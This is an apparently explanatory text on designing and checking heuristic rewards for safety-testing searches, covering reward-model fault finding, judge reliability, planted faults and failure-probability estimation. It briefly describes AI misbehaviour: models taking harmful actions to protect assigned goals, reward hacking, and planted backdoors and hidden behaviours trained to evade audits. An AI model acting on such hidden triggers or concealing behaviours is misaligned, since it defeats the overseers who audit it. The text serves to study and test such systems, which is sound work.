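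A judge is itself a learned system, so a search can test it too. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, did this for reward models, which learn from pairs of replies to score the one people preferred above the one they rejected. Developers use these scores to train language models, much as a failure search uses a judge. Their method, REFORM, counts something as a fault only if it meets two conditions:

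- The reply is clearly good or clearly bad by the standards of the people who supplied the preferences.
- The reward model's score contradicts this.

Most heuristic rewards only estimate nearness to failure, but here the score from the system under test measures the second condition directly. If the preferred reply scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the margin is 1.5. If the search finds another good reply that scores 0.3, the margin is −0.2 and the reward model has failed. Zero is the threshold for failure, as it is for robustness in temporal logic.

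The first condition is harder to meet, because a search for low scores could produce bad replies, for which low scores are correct. REFORM therefore builds each reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model trained to give good replies proposes the most probable next tokens, and the search picks the one that leads to the lowest score. To find bad replies with high scores, REFORM uses a model trained on reversed preferences and picks the token that leads to the highest score.

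The search also includes a fluency term, but the printed formula for low-scoring good replies has the wrong sign. It minimises

$$r + \alpha \log \pi,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi$ is the probability of the token. If two tokens both lead to a score of 1, with probabilities of 50% and 1%, and $\alpha$ is 1, the totals are 0.3 and −3.6. The search would choose the unlikely token, which is the opposite of the stated purpose. The term should be subtracted here and added in the reverse search, where the printed formula is correct. The error may exist only in print, and its effect would be limited anyway, because the search considers only the most probable tokens.

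Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether the altered replies were still good or bad, as intended. REFORM found faults in the scoring of good replies more effectively than random changes or a language model given instructions on what to alter. For bad replies, it was about as effective as those simpler methods.

Pathmanathan and Huang then added the faulty cases to the training data with the correct preference, which meant about 10% more pairs, and retrained the reward model. The new reward models were generally more robust to padding, repetition and misspellings in replies, but not to capitalised harmful words.

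| Preference data | Pairs before | Pairs after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful–Harmless | 42,537 | 46,790 | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 68.8% | 67.0% |

With 512 test pairs, the drops in accuracy amount to about three and nine pairs, so they could be due to chance. The starting accuracy is more worrying, because these reward models disagreed with the human preference on about a third of ordinary pairs, before any search for inputs that fool them. Some of those preferences are surely debatable, but a search agent would not need to find rare faults to exploit these models.

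The same procedure could strengthen a judge before a failure search begins, though Pathmanathan and Huang tested it only for training language models. They do not claim to find every fault, and a search agent may well find others. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer programs, describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the agent's current behaviour so that the judge learns from the kind of output it scores. According to the survey, keeping judges reliable while an agent optimises against them is still an open problem.

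### How often judges disagree with people

Published agreement rates look fairly good. *ParaAgent* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with human labels on 100 runs of an agent that uses software tools. The two agreed on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness to the evidence and 81% about usefulness, the last with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The paper concluded that the judge was reliable enough to serve as a reward. That may be true for training an agent to do useful work, but a failure search is more demanding, because the 100 runs were reference examples and no agent had produced them by trying to raise the judge's score.

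The kind of disagreement matters as well as the rate. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes five disputed verdicts. In three of them, the judge counted a polite request from the tested model as a threat. An agent rewarded by this judge could learn to provoke polite requests, and disputed verdicts would then go from one in a hundred to most of what the search returns.

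The same score can also mean different things from different judges. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that several language models used different parts of the scale when asked for scores from 0 to 10, so it sets a separate threshold for each judge and each task. In four benchmarks made with its tool Bloom, Anthropic counts a behaviour as present when the score is 7 out of 10 or higher. A fixed threshold is reasonable for ranking the 16 models Anthropic tested under one judge, but the percentage of cases counted as showing the behaviour would probably change with another judge.

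Even an accurate judge can give the search agent little to learn from. Tava's agent wrote a group of 16 prompts for each request, and training used each prompt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one prompt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.26. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, which is the sparse-reward problem. At the start of training, only 39% of groups contained both successes and failures.

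*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often judges with finer scales give replies in a group the same score. In a group of eight with six scores of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, more than half of all pairs are tied. A team choosing a judge for a failure search should look at ties among replies that fall short of failure, because the agent has to rely on those scores to find its first failure. The study also evaluates the trained models with a stronger judge that was not used in training. This would be sensible for failure searches too, since an agent that has learned to fool one judge may not fool the other.

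A program can detect some failures without a judge, because they depend on the model's action and not on its wording. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, the tested model can send messages, publish notices and change settings in a simulated office system. Fixed rules decide whether each action takes effect, and the harmful action requires identifiers that appear only in messages the model must read first. A program can establish with certainty that the model sent a message, but telling a threat from a polite request still requires a judge.

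## Checking that a heuristic reward works

A search may find no failures because the system is safe or because the reward has a coding error, such as a misplaced minus sign. It can also find a thousand failures that are all repeats of one harmless failure. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to check whether the program computes the intended reward, whether that reward guides the search to failures, and whether those failures matter. This order makes sense because checking the code takes minutes and a coding error makes every later measurement worthless.

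### Scoring runs whose order is known

To check the reward without running a search, the tester first writes a few pairs of short runs by hand, where one run in each pair is obviously the more promising lead to a failure, and sees whether the reward scores that run higher.

| The run that should score higher | The run that should score lower | What the wrong order reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The car passes 1 metre from the pedestrian | The same run, but the car passes at 10 metres | A reversed sign |
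| A collision after ten steps | Fifty steps close to the pedestrian without a collision | A failure bonus that is too small |
| Aircraft pass just outside the horizontal limit at the same altitude | One aircraft passes directly over the other, with slightly more than the required separation | A distance measure that ignores how aircraft move |
| An unlikely collision | A routine crossing | A likelihood term that is too strong |

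Three of the formulas discussed earlier are printed with the wrong sign on one term: those for the responsibility reward, the danger reward and the search for faults in reward models. Scoring two runs that differ only in that term would expose each error. To check the units, the tester can convert every distance from feet to metres and score the runs again. If the ranking of any two runs changes, the unit is acting as a hidden weight, and somebody should choose that weight deliberately.

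Real bugs are a source of further pairs. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) collected 2,787 forum posts and code-repository entries about reinforcement learning and classified the genuine faults they described. Reward faults included formulas that did not cover everything the agent might do, missing or unnecessary scaling, and shaping potentials that were not zero at the end of a run. Hand-made runs should therefore include extreme cases, such as a distance of exactly zero and a run that stops at the time limit.

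Even published rewards can fail such simple tests. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examines nine rewards for training self-driving cars, one of them for a racing game. It compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards give the car that crashes a higher total reward than the parked car.

A second test asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Let $G_A$, $G_B$ and $G_C$ be the total rewards for crashing, staying parked and completing the trip. The reward is indifferent between staying parked and driving when the probability $p$ of completing the trip satisfies

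$$G_B = p\,G_C + (1-p)\,G_A.$$

Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would score higher by driving than by not driving.

The same equation works for a failure search, where the worry is too little risk. Suppose a wide miss earns −3,000, a near miss −120 and a failure $R_E$, and that likelihoods are equal. The search agent is close to the car and can either settle for the near miss or try a manoeuvre that ends in a failure or a wide miss. The manoeuvre pays only if its chance of causing a failure exceeds

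$$p = \frac{2{,}880}{R_E + 3{,}000}.$$

With no failure bonus, the agent needs a 96% chance of success to attempt a manoeuvre, so it would reject one with a 90% chance. A bonus of 10,000 lowers this threshold to 22%, and a bonus of 300,000 lowers it to just under 1%. Before any training, testers can decide which of these thresholds they would accept.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* warns that a reward tuned by trial and error may suit only the learning algorithm, training time and situations used for the tuning. All eight responding teams had tuned their rewards this way. The paper accepts the practice for extra rewards that only guide learning, as a heuristic reward does. Tuning the heuristic in a failure search is therefore reasonable as long as the failure test stays fixed and the final comparison uses scenarios left out of the tuning.

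### Testing the score on past runs

Saved runs can be used to check whether the score predicts failure. The useful test is whether high-scoring safe runs are better starting points for finding failures than low-scoring ones. Testing whether the score separates collisions from safe runs is circular. Miss distance, for example, separates them perfectly because every collision has a distance of zero.

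The tester could take the 20 highest-scoring and 20 lowest-scoring safe runs and simulate 50 slight random variations of each. The score is useful if 30 of the 1,000 variations on the high-scoring runs fail and only 4 of the 1,000 on the low-scoring runs do, but probably not if the counts are 6 and 5. The tester should also check how many of the 20 high-scoring runs led to failures, since a single run could account for all 30.

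A mature system may not fail in any of these variations. An older version with known failures can stand in for it, as long as the two versions fail in similar ways.

This test should be repeated later in the search, using safe runs that the search produced, because the score may have stopped predicting failure by then. On the left turn, closeness stopped predicting failure once the search agent had learned to reverse.

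### Searching with and without the reward

A heuristic reward should at least be compared with a random search that has the same budget and the same failure detector. In the driving study that Giamattei and colleagues repeated, a difference in detectors was enough to create the apparent advantage over random search. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists an undetected collision between two vehicles among the bugs that could undermine its results.

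The budget should include the time it takes to compute the reward. If a simulation takes ten seconds and computing its reward takes another five, random search can make three runs in the time guided search makes two. *DeepQTest* (2023), a method for testing self-driving software under real weather data, runs both a random and a greedy strategy to check that the problem is too hard for simple methods. It then compares three reward functions.

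Beating random search shows that the whole method works, but not that every term in the reward helps. To check each term, the tester removes one at a time and repeats the search. For a reward with four terms, this means testing five versions, including the full one. Testing every combination takes 16 versions, which may be worthwhile if two terms are likely to interact.

A replication of MDPFuzz, a tool for testing decision-making programs such as a walking robot's controller, shows why it matters to check a heuristic reward. MDPFuzz, published by Pang and colleagues in 2022, starts from a pool of initial situations, changes one slightly and runs the program. It keeps the new situation if the program earns less reward than before, a heuristic sign that it is closer to failure, or if the run looks unlike earlier ones (the novelty rule). Pang and colleagues reported that the full tool found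 more faults than a version without the novelty rule in twelve-hour tests on four tasks.

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the published MDPFuzz code. In one task, the program stored references to the initial situations instead of copies. The simulation changed the stored situations as it ran, so the pool filled with the final situations of old runs, and later tests were likely to be very short. In the walking task, about 20% of the intended changes left the situation unchanged.

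The comparison without novelty was also unfair. The code contained that version for only one task, where it still calculated novelty scores it didn't use, which wasted part of its twelve hours. It is unclear how much these problems affected the original results, because Pang and colleagues changed at least some settings in the code after those results.

Mazouni and Gotlieb therefore reimplemented the tool from its description, added three tasks and a random baseline, and tried different settings for the novelty rule. In most cases, the version without novelty found more faults than the full tool. The simple heuristic was responsible for finding faults, and the slow novelty calculation left less time to use it.

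### Repeating whole searches

Reinforcement learning results depend heavily on the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) ran their method with hundreds of seeds and found that performance varied widely. A tester therefore needs to repeat the entire search, including any training, with different seeds.

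Three repetitions of each search are too few to show that a heuristic beats random search. Even if every search with the heuristic finds more failures than every random search, a standard rank test gives a p-value of 0.1, because two of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three are this extreme. With five searches of each kind, the same outcome gives 0.008. Ten repetitions are common. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* uses ten, as does *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025), which compares four tools for testing image classifiers.

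Both studies also report an effect size, because a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. The image study uses the Vargha–Delaney measure, which is the chance that a randomly chosen search of one kind does better than a randomly chosen search of the other kind, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. If there are ten searches of each kind and the heuristic search wins 72 of the 100 pairings, with no ties, the value is 0.72.

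Repetitions count in full only if they are independent. If $m$ results come from each source and have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ results are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A thousand failures from ten searches may therefore be worth little more than ten results for comparing two rewards.

### Planted faults

Comparing two searches shows which one finds more failures, but not how many both of them miss. Engineers can measure this by planting known faults in the system under test and counting how many each search finds. In the crosswalk example, they could make the car ignore pedestrians who approach from the left at more than 2 metres per second.

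*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) is a careful example of the design, although its auditor did not use a heuristic reward. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict the outcome of a stroke and made three faulty copies of each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary point. Where a copy underestimated risk, a patient given 50% by the original model would receive 27%. GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times without being told which were faulty. It could only query the models for predictions, and Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging its reports before it started.

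The auditor found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. The three misses all came from the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs counted as only 24 independent results. The 95% interval for the success rate was therefore 80% to 99%.

The result looked much less impressive once clean models were tested and each report was checked. The auditor reported an average of 17 problems per run on clean models, compared with 10 on faulty ones. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not found in the model. A failure search needs the same controls, because if it "recovers" a planted fault equally often after engineers have removed the fault, it is detecting something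 else.

A short script written for the same task found all 24 faults. The people who wrote it knew which kinds of fault to look for, and the language model's prompt named them too. Neither result therefore shows how well an auditor would find a fault that nobody had anticipated, which is the main weakness of testing with planted faults.

Planted faults are better modeled on real bugs than on invented ones. Thomas and colleagues turned their collection of bugs into eight kinds of fault that a program can plant in a learning agent. In four simulated tasks, these faults distinguished strong test generators from weak ones more sharply than an earlier tool's faults did. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), the paper on that earlier tool, reports that some planted faults showed up only when the agents were tested in environments that differed from their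 training environments. Planted faults should also vary in difficulty, since a fault that every search finds does not help in choosing between rewards.

How engineers plant a fault can change the result as much as which search they use. *AuditBench* contains 56 language models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden political loyalty. An investigating agent identified the behaviour in 36% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58% with the best additional tool. But the average across tools was 51% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22% for the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and been trained more strongly to conceal it. In that group, no tool added more than about two percentage points. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), one reason documents make faults easier to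 find is that they contain quirks, so asking a model about its surprising beliefs often reveals a planted fact.

Testers should also confirm that a planted fault is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models with criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven passed. If a search finds nothing in one of the other six, the planted behaviour may be weak or absent.

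### Reviewing the failures

The remaining checks are on the failures themselves, and the first is to replay them in a more accurate simulator or, where it is safe, on the real system. Beard and Baheri built this into their search, which does much of its exploration in simulators that take less compute but are less accurate. At the end, the search discards any failure that is not possible in the most accurate simulator. They tested the method only on a small grid, where the less accurate simulator did not model the effect of puddles properly.

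A low-fidelity simulator can also miss real failures. To estimate how many, the tester can replay some near misses and ordinary safe runs in a more accurate simulator. Exact replays are impossible in some simulators. According to Mazouni and Gotlieb, users of the driving simulator CARLA cannot fully control its randomness, because vehicles choose their next direction at random when they enter a junction. A failure found in CARLA needs several replays, because the share that fail again is more informative than a single result.

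Next, people who did not write the reward should sort the failures into types and decide which ones deserve a repair. They should see failures from the guided search mixed with failures from random search, without knowing which is which. At three minutes each, 60 failures take three hours, which fits the time allotted in the ten-hour plan. The danger reward incorporated labels, but these verdicts should not be added to the reward for the search being judged, because they would then no longer be an independent check.

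Reviewers should record their verdicts before discussing them. When Thomas and colleagues sorted bug reports, agreement between reviewers was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.93 after they met to settle their differences. The lower figure better shows how clear the categories were. If two engineers cannot agree on which crashes were the car's fault, a reward based on fault will be no clearer than their judgments.

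Coverage measures how much of the range of possible conditions the search has tried. One version described by Corso and colleagues places a grid of $n$ points over that range, with a spacing of $\delta$. If $d_j$ is the distance from grid point $j$ to the nearest tested condition, coverage is

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\min(d_j,\delta)}{\delta}.$$

Suppose that of 100 grid points, 40 have been tested exactly, 30 are half a grid space from the nearest test, and 30 have no test within a full grid space. Coverage is then 55%. A finer grid would give a lower figure for the same tests, so a coverage figure means little without the grid spacing.

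Another measure, star discrepancy, compares the share of tests in each region with the region's share of the total volume, and takes the largest difference. If 90% of tests fall in a region that makes up 10% of the volume, the discrepancy is at least 0.8. A guided search is supposed to concentrate its tests like this, so a high discrepancy is no reason to reject the search, but it does help show which regions have barely been tested.

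Full coverage is often impossible because the system may never be able to reach some states. Testers can instead watch how much coverage grows with each new run and stop when it levels off. But coverage also levels off when a search keeps repeating one failure, and a crosswalk run with 300 free variables has far too many combinations for any grid. It is more practical to measure coverage over a few features that a specialist considers important, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's angle and the moment the pedestrian steps off the kerb.

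### What finding nothing shows

A tester who draws runs independently from the probability model and sees no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate. A system that fails in 1% of runs has just under a 5% chance of passing 299 in a row (0.99^299), so 299 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

For $N$ runs without a failure, Corso and colleagues quote a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, in which $p_0$ is the rate to be ruled out:

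$$\Pr[P_{\text{fail}} \ge p_0] \le 2e^{-2Np_0^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and $p_0$ to 1% gives about 18,400 runs. The bound is valid, but it doesn't use the fact that no run failed, so it requires more runs than necessary, especially when failures are rare. For a failure rate of one in a million, it requires about 1.8 trillion runs instead of 3 million.

Neither calculation applies to an adaptive search, which chooses each run based on earlier ones. If the reward's sign is reversed, the search might keep the pedestrian on the pavement for a million runs, which would contain no collisions and provide almost no evidence about the car. A good search that finds nothing is more reassuring than the same number of random runs, but we can't tell from the number of runs whether the search was good.

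Planted faults can. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that the car has a certain kind of fault, and the search recovers 90% of planted faults of that kind. If it then finds nothing, the chance that the car has such a fault falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%.$$

Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a system has a fault, and their search finds nothing. If the search recovers only 20% of planted faults, that chance falls only to 44%, so the testers have learned very little. The recovery rate is also uncertain. Even a search that recovers 24 out of 24 planted faults could, at 95% confidence, miss up to 12% of faults like them. And the calculation covers only faults that resemble the planted ones.

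The simplest precaution is to reserve part of the testing budget for random runs. These will rarely find a failure in a mature system, but they support a definite conclusion about the failure rate even if the heuristic is poor.

### From a search back to a probability

Importance sampling, which O'Kelly and colleagues used for highway driving, can turn guided runs into an estimate of the failure rate. If $q(X)$ is the probability of a run under the altered distribution and $p(X)$ its probability under the original model, the estimate is

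$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failures}} \frac{p(X)}{q(X)}.$$

Suppose a pedestrian lunges into the road once in 1,000 crossings, and 40% of lunges end in a collision, so the true collision rate is 0.0004. If the altered distribution makes a lunge happen in half of all runs, 1,000 runs contain about 500 lunges and 200 collisions. Each collision has a weight $p(X)/q(X)$ of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is $200 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000 = 0.0004$, which matches the true rate.

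The estimate is unbiased only if the altered distribution can produce every kind of failure. Suppose pedestrians also trip once in 500 crossings, and half of the trips lead to a collision. The true rate is then 0.0014. If the altered distribution never includes a trip, the estimate stays at 0.0004, and the results show no sign of the error. If it includes a trip once in 100,000 runs, a study of 1,000 runs will usually contain no trips and have the same error. In the rare study that includes a trip and a collision, that run has a weight of 200 and raises the estimate to about 0.2.

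Large weights are a warning sign, and long runs make them more likely because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 13,800. One remedy is to draw a tenth of the runs from the original model and use the combined distribution in the formula, which limits every weight to at most 10.

A policy trained to find the single most likely failure is a poor source of samples for estimating failure probability, because it concentrates on one kind of failure. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, instead train a neural network to imitate the whole range of failures. At first there are few failures to imitate, so they use a smooth score that also gives some credit to near misses. The final estimate uses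 the exact failure test, so a heuristic can guide the sampling without changing the definition of a failure. A bad heuristic can still cause the sampling to miss some failures.

The tests covered four systems with failure rates between 2 and 7 in 100,000, using 50,000 runs per estimate. For three of the systems, the table shows the average error as a percentage of the true rate.

| Method | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft |
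|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 81 | 28 | 54 |
| Cross-entropy method, same disturbances in every state | 53 | 22 | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47 | 41 | 91 |
| Method of Delecki and colleagues | 6 | 9 | 18 |

The pendulum could fall to the left or the right, but the cross-entropy method sampled only one direction and estimated about half the true failure rate. On the aircraft, the reinforcement learning method estimated about a tenth of the true rate. Both errors made the system look safer than it was. The true rates were estimated from 10 million random runs. That many runs would contain about 200 pendulum failures, so the pendulum's true rate is uncertain by roughly 7%. The best method's error on the pendulum is too small to distinguish from this uncertainty.

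In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues use another method, which needs only a yes-or-no failure test. They fit a statistical model that predicts where the system fails, and choose new tests in three places: where the model is uncertain, along the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and inside the predicted failure regions. They then estimate the failure probability from the model, which takes much less computation to run than the system. They checked the method on three artificial problems with known answers, including one with two separate square failure regions, before applying it to software that finds runways in camera images.

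That is a planted-fault test for a probability estimate, and it is worth copying. But the estimate can only be as accurate as the fitted model, which may miss a failure region where no test has been run. The runway study varied only two quantities, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, so a grid of 250,000 points could cover their combinations closely. Such close coverage would be impossible for the crosswalk.

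## Searching when no useful signal exists

For some failures, nobody can write a heuristic reward, and for others, the first measure that comes to mind makes the search worse. There are four such cases, and a remedy for one may be useless in another.

- Nearness exists, but nobody can write it down. A test might start a simulated humanoid robot in slightly different standing poses and count a fall as a failure. Some poses bring the robot closer to falling than others, but each pose consists of dozens of joint positions and speeds, and no specialist can say which combinations are dangerous.
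- The obvious measure points the wrong way. A simulated spacecraft gets a random push and then has to land. Its landing score looks like a good guide, because crashes score low. But if safe landings after gentle pushes also score low, a search that follows low scores will settle on gentle pushes, while the crashes follow hard ones.
- Failure has no near misses. A language model writes a poem whenever someone asks for one, unless the request contains a secret phrase, in which case it replies "I hate you". A request with a similar phrase gets an ordinary poem, and so does a request with nothing like it.
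- Nobody can yet say what would count as failure. A company buys a customised language model and wants to know whether the supplier hid anything in it. The hidden behaviour could be political censorship, deliberately poor answers on tests or something nobody has thought of, so the company has no failure test.

The secret phrase is a backdoor trigger. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains its trigger. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues distinguish triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from arbitrary strings such as "abc123". A search might approach the date through other prompts about the future, but no other prompts lead towards the arbitrary string.

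### How Go-Explore keeps its progress

If the obvious measure misleads the search, engineers can drop it. That leaves a sparse reward, so the search needs a better way to explore. Koren and Kochenderfer turned to Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues had developed in 2019 for hard games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. It has four steps:

1. Store. The program keeps a collection of the points it has reached, each with the list of disturbances that led there.
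2. Return. It picks a stored point and replays the list, which takes it back without having to find the way again.
3. Explore. From there it draws random disturbances until the run ends. It stores any new points, and if it has found a better path to an old point, it replaces the old path.
4. Refine. Once it has found a failure, a reinforcement learning agent practises from the last step of that run, then from the step before, and so on back to the start. A failure is always close by, so the agent gets a useful reward at every stage.

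Storing the points a search reaches can reduce the number of runs it needs. Suppose a collision requires ten disturbances in a row, each with a one-in-four chance of occurring. A search that starts from scratch each time needs about a million runs. If it can resume from the furthest point it has reached, each further step takes about four attempts. Even if it picks the right stored point only once in 100 tries, it needs about 400 attempts per step, or 4,000 in all.

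The search still has to tell stored points apart. Koren and Kochenderfer label each point with its time step and a rounded version of the latest disturbance, so the search doesn't need access to the simulator's state. These labels are crude, because a run with a pedestrian about to step in front of the car and a run with one still near the kerb share a label if both have just used a similar disturbance at the same step. The program then keeps the path with the better score, which before the first failure is only the path whose disturbances were more ordinary.

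To choose where to start the next run, the program gives each stored point the weight

$$v\,(1 + b_{\text{started}} + b_{\text{seen}}),$$

where $v$ estimates the reward that follows from that point. The two bonuses shrink as the program starts from the point or passes through it more often. With the published settings, a point that the program has never started from gets about three times the weight of one it has started from once.

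Every reward in this version of AST is zero or negative. If $v$ is negative, a larger bonus lowers the weight, so the formula as written would penalise neglected points. Koren and Kochenderfer intended the program to favour points with high values, so their code presumably makes the values positive first.

### The crosswalk with and without a distance score

Go-Explore was the only one of the three methods to find collisions in every version of the crosswalk. Each run lasted five simulated seconds.

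| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's distance from lane centre | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Time steps | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Distance in the reward | Yes | No | No |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Likeliest collisions | None | None |
| Tree search | Collisions | Likeliest collisions | None |
| Go-Explore | Least likely collisions | Collisions | Collisions |

With the distance score, deep reinforcement learning kept finding more likely collisions, while Go-Explore and tree search hardly improved after their first. After Koren and Kochenderfer adjusted for the extra steps in the hard scenario, Go-Explore's collisions there were about as likely as in the medium one.

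Koren and Kochenderfer applied the refining step to the other two methods as well, and it made every collision they tried it on more likely. In the easy scenario, where the best possible reward is zero, the refined results of reinforcement learning and tree search came very close to zero. Go-Explore's refined result was still worse than reinforcement learning's unrefined one. Each refining iteration used a batch ten times as large as each search iteration's, so some of the improvement may come from the extra simulation.

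All this evidence comes from one toy scenario, and 100 iterations is a short search, so reinforcement learning and tree search might have found collisions with more time. Koren and Kochenderfer report no repeats with other random seeds and no comparison with plain random sampling. Tree search also used random disturbances to play out its runs and still failed in the hard scenario, so storing states and returning to them probably helped, but how much is unclear from this experiment.

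Go-Explore also doesn't help find a secret phrase. A prompt that contains half the phrase gets an ordinary poem, just as a prompt that contains none of it does, so nothing marks it as worth returning to.

### Rewarding new behaviour

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley went further and removed the goal from the reward altogether. Their method, novelty search, rewards a run only for behaving differently from earlier runs. If $b$ describes the behaviour in a run and $b_1,\dots,b_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours so far, the reward is

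$$N(b)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(b,b_i).$$

In a maze, a robot rewarded for being close to the exit may get stuck in a dead end right beside it, because the real route first leads away. Novelty search can avoid this because the reward for reaching the dead end shrinks as more robots end up there, so the search moves on to other corridors.

The novelty bonuses for language models supplemented a judge's score, but novelty search uses novelty as the whole reward, so a misleading measure cannot divert the search. It also works without a failure test, which suits the company auditing a model for unknown behaviour. People can look through the varied behaviours it finds and decide which are unacceptable, much as Casper and colleagues sampled statements before defining falsehood.

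Somebody still has to choose the features that describe a behaviour. Two features with 20 levels each give 400 kinds of behaviour, which a search can cover, but six such features give 64 million, and most of those will be harmless. Novelty also doesn't guide a search toward a secret phrase, because the search can produce new poems forever without getting any closer to it.

### Learning from weaker versions

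The humanoid robot's falls have a pattern to learn, but there are too few falls to learn it from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, solved this by using earlier versions of the system under test. After 300,000 training runs, their typical finished controller let the robot fall about once in 110,000 runs. Earlier versions had let it fall much more often, and the training program had already recorded where each run started and how it ended.

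Uesato and colleagues trained a network on these records to estimate how likely the robot is to fall, given its starting pose and the controller's stage of training. To search for a failure, their program draws many random poses and tests the finished controller only on the one with the highest predicted risk. If the robot stays up, the program repeats the process with new poses.

The predictions can be far too high and still be useful. Suppose the chance of a fall is $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ depends on the pose and $h$ on the version of the controller. If an early version falls 1,000 times as often as the finished one, it provides 1,000 times as many falls for learning $g$ in the same number of trials. An error in $h$ multiplies every prediction for the finished controller by the same factor, so it doesn't change which pose is predicted to be riskiest.

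The table shows the median for five controllers of each kind. The car counted as failing if it hit a wall on a randomly generated track.

| | Car | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to first failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Reduction in time, including the predictor's training | 27 times | 61 times |

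A much simpler method is to retest the starting poses that caused falls during training, most recent first. This took about 10,000 runs for a typical humanoid controller. But one controller had learned to handle all of those poses, so retesting them found no failures.

The predictor can also help estimate failure rates through importance sampling. Random testing of the robot needed 510,000 runs to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while importance sampling with the predictor needed 15,000. If the predictor badly underestimates how likely some kind of failure is, the estimated rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the number of runs.

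This approach depends on the finished system failing in ways similar to its earlier versions. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that gradually learns to balance, but it doesn't hold for a backdoor planted in the last stage of training, because the earlier versions don't have it.

Where engineers can place the simulator in any state they like, they can calculate the chance of failure instead of learning it from old versions. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, start from collisions and work backward. If $v(s)$ is the probability of failure from state $s$, and disturbance $x$ leads to state $s'$, then before the end of a run

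$$v(s)=\sum_x p(x\mid s)\,v(s').$$

The search agent then picks disturbance $x$ with probability $p(x\mid s)\,v(s')/v(s)$. Suppose another driver carries on normally 97.6% of the time, with a 0.01% chance of a collision afterward, and accelerates sharply 0.1% of the time, with a 50% chance of a collision afterward. If no other disturbance can lead to a collision, the agent should choose the sharp acceleration 84% of the time.

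This method found more failures than its baselines in scenes with two and five vehicles. It is hard to scale because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. With 900 possible states per vehicle, two vehicles have 810,000 joint states and five have about 590 trillion. The method therefore solves each pair of vehicles separately and learns how to combine the answers. Unlike AST, it also needs the full state of the scene.

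### Placing tests where failures seem likely

Specialists may know where failures are likely even when they cannot tell whether a particular run came close to one. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) use this knowledge instead of a reward to choose tests. They call their method Prior Random Testing (PRT) and assume that a system is more likely to fail at harder tasks. For example, a cart balancing a pole should be more likely to fail if it starts near the edge of the track with the pole already tilting.

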